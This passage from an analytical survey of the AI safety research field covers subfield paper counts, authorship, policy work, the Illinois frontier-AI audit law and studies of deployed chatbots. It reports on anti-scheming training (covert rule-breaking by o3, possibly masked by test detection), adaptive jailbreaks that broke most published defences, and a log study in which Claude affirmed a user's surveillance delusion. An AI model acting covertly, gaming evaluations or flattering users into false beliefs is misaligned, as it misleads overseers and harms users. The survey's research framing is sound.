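These checks show that two models can apply the same instructions consistently, but not that the instructions define safety research correctly. They also miss any paper that both models misclassified in the same way. The close match between the two columns of the table above is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the tracker used an earlier model from the same DeepSeek family and nearly identical classes, so it would tend to repeat the same mistakes. Changing the definition affects the result far more than changing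 the model does. Most of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety fell outside Silva and Oduro's class.

### What the papers study

The two conference counts use similar lists of subfields, though they assign papers to them differently.

| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten venues, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
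| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| All safety papers, including other subfields | 2,328 | 2,182 |

**Interpretability** researchers try to work out what happens inside a model between the prompt and the answer. A language model runs on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than written by hand. Researchers look for patterns of activity in the model that correspond to ideas a person would recognise, then alter a pattern and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model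 activated a representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

**Alignment training** changes a model's weights so that it behaves as its developers intend. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Developers can also have another AI system rate the answers against a written list of principles (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*). In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against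 deception before acting. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%, though part of the improvement may have come from the model detecting that it was being tested. Silva and Oduro point to a 2025 conference paper that found alignment training harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. They class that paper as ethics, so it is not among the 398.

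**Red-teaming** researchers attack a model to find inputs that make it misbehave, while **adversarial robustness** researchers try to build models that withstand such attacks. Many papers do some of both, which may help explain why the tracker has more than twice as many robustness papers as Silva and Oduro but only about two-thirds as many on red-teaming. Attackers have been doing better than defenders. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, designed new attacks tailored to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero for attackers, but the new attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, so testing a defence only against old attacks shows little about how well it works.

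**Scalable oversight** addresses the problem that human feedback is unreliable when people don't understand the work they're judging. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and point out each other's errors so that a less capable judge can decide. Another, according to Delaney and colleagues, is to have a person work with many copies of a trusted model, train a stronger model to imitate the whole team, and repeat. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games, then estimated how often supervision would succeed across a large gap in ability (400 points on a rating scale borrowed from chess). They estimated about 52% for debate, which is too low to rely on as a safeguard, and under 14% for the other three games, which included spotting a flaw hidden in computer code.

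**Dangerous-capability evaluation** tests whether a model could help someone do serious damage, or do it by itself. Researchers usually set tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, since they can't ask a model to help build a real weapon. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the test. This is good evidence that o3 could provide information a would-be attacker might need, but weaker evidence that a novice with the model could do the laboratory work, because the test didn't include any.

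### Has the field moved from robustness to interpretability?

According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. Newer topics, including dangerous-capability evaluation, scheming and monitoring, started with almost no papers.

Silva and Oduro, by contrast, found that interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. The combined share for attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluations rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason, fell from 18% to under 1%.

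I would not put much weight on either starting point, to use a phrase the numbers justify: 18% of 34 papers is six papers.

Differences in definition probably explain much of the rest. Silva and Oduro don't count work on the robustness of narrow systems, such as image recognition, as safety research. Such work was common in the early years, so excluding it makes interpretability look dominant in 2020. An older study also suggests that interpretability was already a major topic by 2019. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases of scholarly work up to 2019 and found that interpretability, defined to include explainable AI, contributed more to the field's growth than any other topic.

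Interpretability is the largest subfield overall in both recent counts, at 28% of safety papers in the tracker and 35% at the ten venues. The number of papers in nearly every area also rose steeply in both, so interpretability's share can fall even as its number of papers grows sharply.

### How few papers address catastrophe directly

Much of the public case for AI safety research rests on catastrophic risks, but few conference papers are directly about them. Silva and Oduro found 28 papers published over six years, or 1.3% of safety papers, in four subfields combined: dangerous-capability evaluation; scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers; control, meaning methods for preventing damage even from a model working against its developers; and biological risk.

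The same four subfields have 101 papers in the tracker, or 4.3%. The tracker includes 2026, when these topics were more popular, but it also covers fewer venues, so the models must have drawn the subfield boundaries differently too. The share varies more than threefold between two similar methods, so it is only a rough estimate, though it is small in both cases.

Research in the other 96% or more can also bear on catastrophic risk. A reliable way to read a model's internal states could expose deception, even if the interpretability paper that introduced it was written for another purpose. A paper can also count as safety research but have little to do with severe risks. The tracker's team wanted to score papers for their relevance to existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) but gave up because language models judged it poorly and people sometimes disagreed.

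A more serious objection is that conferences are the wrong place to look, because researchers often put this kind of work in preprints, technical reports, blog posts and system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* itself says that a large part of safety research never goes through the main conferences. For example, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reviews safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It lists work on alignment safety cases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and none of the cited work had gone through formal peer review. The likely reason is that the field moves too fast to wait for peer review.

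The frontier developers' own papers also support the objection. Of the 80 that Delaney and colleagues collected, nine (11%) were about testing models for dangerous capabilities, compared with 0.5% of safety papers at the ten venues and 2.4% in the tracker. But none of the 80 was about control, so not all of the missing work was on company websites in 2024.

The 28 papers are a poor estimate of how much research there is on catastrophic risks, and nobody has a good one. They are a better measure of how much of it has passed peer review at a major conference. That matters because an argument that a model is safe to release deserves at least as much outside criticism as a new way to train one. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that much interesting safety work appeared only in preprints or in blogs and their comments, which made ideas harder to share and easier to reinvent. Some organisations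 also withheld work for security reasons.

### Who writes the papers?

Most of the growth comes from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. The tracker's team searched the full text of safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. They found a connection to at least one of these in five of nine papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve.

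The search covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements, and the team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure to about 17%. The list of safety groups is a larger source of uncertainty, since small groups missing from it count as outsiders. Even so, the list would have to be very incomplete for the true figure to be above 50%.

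Organisations also rank differently depending on how papers are credited. MATS led 48 papers, the Canadian institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. Mila's count is probably too high, because the classifier more readily credited it with papers that its members had only co-written. If each paper is credited to every affiliated organisation, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51, because company researchers often co-author or mentor projects that others lead. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is acknowledged in 120 papers, and the next, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10.

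Dedicated AI safety organisations account for very little of ETO's broad count. Carnegie Mellon University published the most articles from 2019 to 2024, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The ten companies with the most articles include the German engineering firm Robert Bosch, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. China's output grew by 365% over the period and India's by 1,481%, compared with 66% for the United States.

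If five in six frontier safety papers have no visible link to the organisations and funders on the list, a grant to a safety non-profit influences most of the literature only indirectly, through ideas that other researchers pick up. The tracker's team concludes that improving the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work would be more useful than continuing to raise the number of papers. That seems plausible, though paper counts alone can't establish it.

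### Safety in the developers' own publications

Frontier developers have access to the most capable models, so what they choose to study matters more than one would expect from the number of papers they publish. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability and 10 about robustness. One was about model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the problem. None was about risks from AI systems interacting with each other.

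Commercial incentives explain some of this pattern. Human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass the company that owns it, so a company has reasons to pay for it whatever it thinks about long-term risks. Delaney and colleagues expected no similar pressure to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or designs that are safe from the start, such as systems with mathematical proofs about their behaviour. They suggested these areas might progress slowly without outside funding. Their collection of papers ends in mid-2024, before most of the growth in safety papers, so it may not reflect companies' current priorities.

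In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) estimated safety's share of developers' research by having a language model classify publications by title. The sample included 59 posts from OpenAI's research blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's publications list. Safety's share was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023.

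The data are too limited to support that conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, a post on a company's front page isn't equivalent to an entry in an index of papers, and the uncertainty ranges for the companies overlap or nearly do. Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a worse problem, that the search had missed a separate alignment blog where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. Some of the apparent decline could therefore be the result of posts moving to that blog. Finke accepted that the analysis needed a second version.

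Another reader doubted that any version could work with public data. Developers publish a good deal of their safety research but very little of what makes their best language models more capable, because competitors would use it. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to those models, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it divides its work on them between safety and capability. A company could therefore double its secret capability research without changing its published safety share.

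## What does the policy side of the field do, and how large is it?

Policy and other non-technical work made up 44% of McAleese's 2025 headcount. Yet policy accounts for only about 1% of the safety papers at leading machine learning conferences, mainly because these conferences publish experiments, algorithms and proofs. Policy researchers write for officials, legislators and company boards, and they publish reports, technical standards, replies to government consultations and law journal articles. Some of their work becomes clauses in bills, which don't credit them.

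*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, is a good example of policy work. It has 48 authors, runs to over 100 pages and ends with recommendations for insurers, philanthropists and government buyers. It contains no experiment, and a count of conference papers would miss it.

The headcount also includes people who don't do research. Its list of 45 non-technical organisations has a category for each one, and their staff add up to 223 FTEs in governance, 161 in research, 79 in advocacy, 20 in forecasting and 6 in whistleblower support and monitoring of companies. The categories are loose, with the AI Futures Project, best known for its forecasts, under advocacy and Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, under governance. The list also leaves out Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two American groups that try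 to influence legislation. Advocacy's true share is therefore probably higher than the one-sixth in the list.

### What policy workers produce

Government institutes test models and advise officials. According to Brundage and colleagues, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But when outside testers need non-public information, the developer can heavily influence when they test, what they test and what they publish. The European AI Office has more leverage because it helps enforce the AI Act. Its main product so far is a code of practice, published in July 2025, that describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the act.

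Other policy specialists design company safety frameworks, in which a developer describes which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues reported in their second update that at least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. They also found that it is often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm, so a company can follow its framework without knowing whether it works.

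Work on standards and audits is meant to make such promises checkable. Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels" for how far an audit can be trusted. At the first level, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, they see more non-public information and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and say the top two are not yet feasible.

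Incident reporting is meant to let governments learn from failures that companies might otherwise not disclose. It is still at an early stage in the US federal government. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, told the official Emil Michael in October 2026 to establish reporting mechanisms.

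International work has produced more shared evidence than binding agreements. The update by Bengio and colleagues, for example, has an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, and endorses no particular policy. That neutrality probably helps governments that disagree about regulation accept the same account of the evidence.

Forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach particular capabilities, so that officials can prepare. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a well-known example, describes how AI development might accelerate. Forecasts and trend estimates also reach legislators in simpler forms. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, said during the debate over an Illinois bill that model capabilities double every four months. Researchers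 have measured doubling times for particular things, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, but there is no agreed unit for measuring capabilities as a whole.

### Where research ends and advocacy begins

A researcher tries to find out whether a policy would work, while an advocate tries to get it adopted. The same person can do both, but the jobs reward different habits. Wisor also testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could provide meaningful assistance in building a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues had written more cautiously in November 2025 that three developers could not rule this out. Qualifications like "could not rule out" tend to be dropped before a claim reaches a committee, although the companies may have found stronger evidence by May 2026, and the testimony's wording is a reporter's paraphrase.

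Election spending is even further from research. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, opposes most AI regulation. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million behind it and had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026. On the other side, Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a California legislator.

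Hashim and Irwin conclude that the safety coalition is willing to outspend its opponents. The coalition sums they list total about $8 million, well short of $28.4 million, but those sums cover only recent spending, and Leading the Future reported no new donations in the last quarter. None of this money pays for research, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of the research budget, even when the same donors also fund research.

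### How outside audits became law in Illinois

Independent audits of frontier developers became a requirement in state law just over a year after experts recommended them. In June 2025, a California working group on AI policy recommended third-party audits, arguing that transparency and independent risk assessment were needed to align companies' commercial incentives with public welfare. New York's RAISE Act bill also included an audit requirement. Neither state's final law has one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

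New York's RAISE Act still required an annual independent audit when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments removed the requirement by the end of March 2026, along with a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that dropping the audits brought the law into line with California's.

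Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026, between the signing and the amendments. It is the most detailed case for such audits, but it may not have shaped the Illinois law, whose audit clause looks more like the one New York had just dropped. Both clauses require a yearly audit by an independent third party and a published report with redactions.

In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech first introduced a broader bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The legislature instead passed SB 315, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored in the Senate and Didech in the House. The bill's official history is misleading because SB 315 dates from January 2025 but began as technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB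 315) including testing requirement*. The Senate later replaced the entire text.

The AI version was announced on 13 May 2026. That day the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Within a week, amendments specified who could do the audits, what they had to cover and how to protect company secrets. Schweikert reports that the amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. They also delayed the law from 2027 to 2028. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, 54 days after the announcement.

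OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. An OpenAI representative told senators in April that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Large companies often prefer one set of rules to many, so their support is only weak evidence that the law is lenient. Comparing the law with Didech's earlier bill is more informative.

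| | Didech's earlier bill | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model that poses unreasonable catastrophic risk | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Child safety | Large chatbot providers must plan for risks and report incidents | Not covered |
| Theft of a model's weights | Developer must report it | Developer must report it if it results in death or injury |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
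| What the auditor examines | Compliance, unclear promises, redactions and possibly misleading statements | Compliance and internal controls |
| Attorney General's access to the audit report | Full version | Redacted version |
| Auditor's independence | A "reputable" third party | No financial interest in the developer, and a fee that does not depend on the result |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

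The final law is stronger in some respects, including the reporting deadline and the rules on auditors' independence. But it no longer requires anyone to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow that framework. A catastrophic risk here means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

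Wisor, who helped shape the law, pointed out that a company could do everything its framework promises and still release something risky. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights, but lets the company set the thresholds. Losing the check on unclear promises makes this weakness worse, because a vague commitment is easier to meet than a precise one.

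The law also covers less than Brundage and colleagues wanted. They would have auditors examine harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, which rarely reach the law's threshold of 50 casualties in one incident. Illinois requires one audit a year, but they warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software, so they recommend continuous monitoring and extra reviews after major releases.

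Even these audits may not happen as planned. They start in 2028, and skipping the first one would cost a company at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue that brings it under the law. Congress could also replace the requirement before then. In November 2026, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described a draft federal law that would require regular reviews by registered outside evaluators and override some state laws on outside evaluation. The draft would go further than the Illinois law by letting the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe.

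### Does the field need more rules or better methods?

Nobody has a good way to calculate the right ratio of policy staff to technical researchers. People who argue about the balance mostly disagree about what is limiting progress on safety.

Voluntary safety work can be useful. Developers fixed problems that the British and American institutes found, without a law like the one in Illinois requiring them to. But some people think technical solutions achieve little unless rules require companies to use them. Safeguards and audits cost money, so a company that pays for them can lose ground to one that doesn't. Brundage and colleagues add that customers can't easily tell the two apart, because the less careful company can make the same claims more cheaply. This is a good argument for rules that apply to every large developer.

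Industry groups reply that a law can't require methods that don't exist. NetChoice (2026), a trade group, told Illinois legislators that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. Bramwell (2026) similarly argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The critics have a point, since the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and even Brundage and colleagues say that audits need a meaningful set of safety standards to measure companies against.

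But the objection applies more strongly to Didech's earlier bill, which Illinois didn't pass, than to the law it enacted. Deciding whether a model poses an unreasonable risk would require methods that researchers are still developing. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, and whether a named executive reviewed the results, is closer to ordinary compliance work. NetChoice also objected that the term "unreasonable catastrophic risk" is vague, but that term appears only in the earlier bill, not in the enacted law's section on frameworks and audits. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of startups and small AI companies, warned about the cost to firms with few or no lawyers. Very few of those firms reach the law's threshold of $500 million in revenue, though he expects it to cover more companies as the industry grows.

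A legal requirement can also help create the missing profession. California passed two laws in September 2026 that set up a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). They don't require developers to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois will require audits but won't certify auditors. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* mentions three research organisations, METR, Transluce and AVERI, as possible auditors. Staff from all three helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, so some of the people who argued for audits could end up being paid to do them. That is a reason to want someone else to set the standards, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

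A third complaint is that policy groups lack variety. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations and that most follow the same strategy. His main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and given more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

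Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that, by Leicht's account, ignored the safety provisions and linked the override of state laws to murders and school shootings. He thinks the groups bet that waiting would bring a better deal and that they needed to keep a broad alliance with labour unions, child safety campaigners and populists, many of whom would never trade state laws for narrow safety rules. Both bets could be reasonable, but he worries that nearly everyone made them, so a politician who cared about frontier safety but was open to compromise had no one to turn to for support.

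Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass, so this episode can't show that a more varied set of groups would have changed the outcome. New safety PACs have since made the field larger, but not necessarily more varied. If they all support the same candidates for the same reasons, more money will not give a legislator like the one he describes another source of support.

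## How much of the research looks at systems already in use?

Auditors and lawmakers need to know what AI systems do once people rely on them, and laboratory tests show only part of this. Strauss and colleagues tried to find out how much research looks at systems already in use. Their collection of papers on generative AI runs from January 2020 to March 2025 and covers five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

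### High-stakes uses

Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of the generative AI papers for words connected with eight high-stakes areas. They found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output). These counts again credit each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

| Area | Company papers | University papers | Share classed as safety research |
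|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 28 | 55% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 26% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 18% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 38% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 85% |
| Persuasion and other effects on behaviour | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 28% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 94% |

Over a third of the company papers concern hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and similar errors. A chatbot that invents things loses customers, so companies benefit directly from that research. Misinformation mostly harms people other than the customer who generates it, and companies had 8 papers on it, compared with 53 from universities.

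The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so they don't mean that 96% of company safety research ignores high-stakes uses. Going by the last column of the table, roughly 115 of the papers on high-stakes uses are safety research. That is about one in six of the 693 safety papers left after the adjustment for authorship, or somewhat less if some papers appear under two headings. Many of the other papers on high-stakes uses presumably apply language models to medicine or finance without studying the risks.

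The keyword lists also miss some relevant papers and count some irrelevant ones. The medical list consists of "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss an abstract that mentions only doctors and patients. The keyword "financial" would match a paper on predicting share prices. The behavioural list includes "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training. This usually has little to do with users.

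None of the 22 behavioural papers covered addiction or the relationships that people form with chatbots. The search terms included "addictive" but no word for companionship, attachment, loneliness or dependence, so the search would usually have missed a paper on emotional attachment to a chatbot. The result is good evidence that the topic was rare at these institutions, but only weak evidence that nobody there had studied it.

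The 4% also includes papers on high-stakes topics that don't study a system in use, such as one that measures hallucinations on a fixed set of questions in the laboratory. Strauss and colleagues made a rougher but more relevant estimate by using two language models to pick out the testing and evaluation papers that used data from live products, studied users or monitored systems in operation. The estimated share was 15% to 35%, with little difference between companies and universities, but the models left many papers unclassified. Only four papers in the whole collection were about moderation and filtering, which nearly every chatbot company relies on.

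The collection leaves out system cards and anything that companies kept to themselves. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons why companies hold safety research back: competitors could use it to improve their own models, attackers could learn how to defeat a safeguard, or nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. Strauss and colleagues report no human check of the language model's labels. The data end in March 2025, before most of the studies of chatbot users described below.

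### Evidence from people and products

Silva and Oduro looked at the kind of evidence each paper uses. Of the 2,182 frontier safety papers in the ten conferences they studied, 0.8% (about 17) draw on deployed systems and 0.4% (about 9) audit one. In AI ethics research the figures are 4.8% and 4.9%, or a little over 200 papers each. About 1% of safety papers use data from human participants, compared with 10% of ethics papers. Nearly all the safety papers (94%) rely on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, and 38% examine a model's internal workings.

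These percentages probably understate the research on deployed systems. Silva and Oduro put some papers on deployed models in their reliability class, so the safety total leaves them out. They covered ten conferences, but not medical journals or the main conferences on human-computer interaction, where studies of real users often appear. A language model assigned the evidence labels from abstracts, and they give no figures for its reliability. With only 17 papers in a category, a few mistakes would change the percentage noticeably. Still, the same method found a share about six times as high among ethics papers at the same conferences, and the reliability class is unlikely to explain all of that difference. Even in ethics, only 5% of papers use evidence from deployed systems.

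The contrast is larger for harm. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. The definitions explain part of this gap, because the ethics class consists of research on harm to people, while a safety paper that mentions only "harmful content" or catastrophic risk doesn't count as mentioning harm. The share also varies by topic, from 2% in interpretability to 22% in red-teaming and 46% in auditing. An interpretability researcher studying how a model stores facts has no particular reason to mention harm to people. More surprisingly, the overall share rose only from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25, while hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots.

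*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases, at most 10% of which link their claims to monitoring of the system in operation. Without that link, a safety case can go out of date unnoticed when the developer updates the model or gives it new tools.

### How researchers study a system in use

Researchers can learn about a deployed system from usage logs, company investigations of misuse, trials with users, outside audits and incident reports, each of which misses different things.

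**Usage logs** are the best source for how common a problem is. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or with decisions that went against their values. They worked in four steps:

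1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three problems. It also rated four conditions that might make them worse: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability.
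3. Opus wrote a description of the relevant behaviour at each level of severity.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group without quoting anyone, so that the researchers could look for patterns without reading people's chats.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, a user suspected they were under surveillance and Claude emphatically agreed. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe problems appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development, so an average over all conversations hides this difference.

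Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, people had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, for example by sending a message it drafted and later regretting it. These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret a message don't report it to the chatbot afterward.

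The ratings may be wrong in the other direction. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Small errors also matter a lot when a problem is rare. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. I trust the comparison between topics more than the exact rates, because such errors would have to vary a lot by topic to produce the differences between them.

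A separate analysis of conversations that users had chosen to rate found that those with a moderate or severe problem got a thumbs-up more often than average. This matters because alignment training relies on human approval. The users may have been too pleased by flattery to notice a problem, or may have wanted someone else to decide.

**Company threat reports** cover deliberate misuse, which the log study excluded. A company's investigators typically look for suspicious accounts, work out what their users were doing, close the accounts and publish some of the cases. Anthropic's report for March 2025, which Strauss and colleagues discuss, described recruitment fraud, malware development and a network of political bots on social media, all done with Claude's help. Such cases show that a kind of misuse happens in practice, which no laboratory test can show. They don't show how common it is,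 because the company chooses which cases to publish and can't count the ones it missed. Strauss and colleagues complain that the cases had not led to a proportionate investment in research on safeguards for deployed systems.

**Trials with users** can test whether a chatbot caused a problem, which logs can't settle because someone who already believes in a conspiracy may go looking for a chatbot that agrees. In a trial, researchers would randomly assign volunteers to different versions of a chatbot, perhaps one that readily agrees and one that questions doubtful claims, and measure their beliefs or loneliness before and after several weeks. Because the assignment is random, a consistent difference between the groups is probably an effect of the chatbot. Trials are slow and expensive, and they can't ethically include the people most at risk, since it would be wrong to give a flattering chatbot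 to someone in a mental health crisis as an experiment. This may partly explain why so few safety papers use human participants.

**Outside audits** are supposed to provide a view independent of the developer. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders report about seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. It scores 186 reports that developers issued with new models, and 248 sources that appeared after release, on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

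The comparison is a little unfair to the developers. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, whereas a release report scored zero on any subject it skipped. The scores also measure how detailed an evaluation is, not how good it is. More importantly, the study covers only evaluations of the models themselves, not of their effects on people and society. An outsider can send a released model thousands of questions and publish a careful study of its biases without learning anything about what happens to its users. A full audit would also examine the company's own records, as the audits under the Illinois law are meant to.

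**Incident analysis** starts with reported harms and looks for what may have led to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports from chatbot users and people who knew them. The researchers coded each report for the person's circumstances, the type of delusion, the chatbot's behaviour and the outcome. They judged that 102 of the reports involved delusions. To see which features tended to occur together, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of reports with both features by the number with at least one. A high value can suggest which chatbot behaviours to study further, but it doesn't show that one feature caused the other.

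Chat logs give more detail than the memories of the people affected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines logs from 19 people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers collected logs through a survey and a support organisation called the Human Line Project, then excluded those that were in other languages, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusion. Journalists had independently confirmed the events in some cases.

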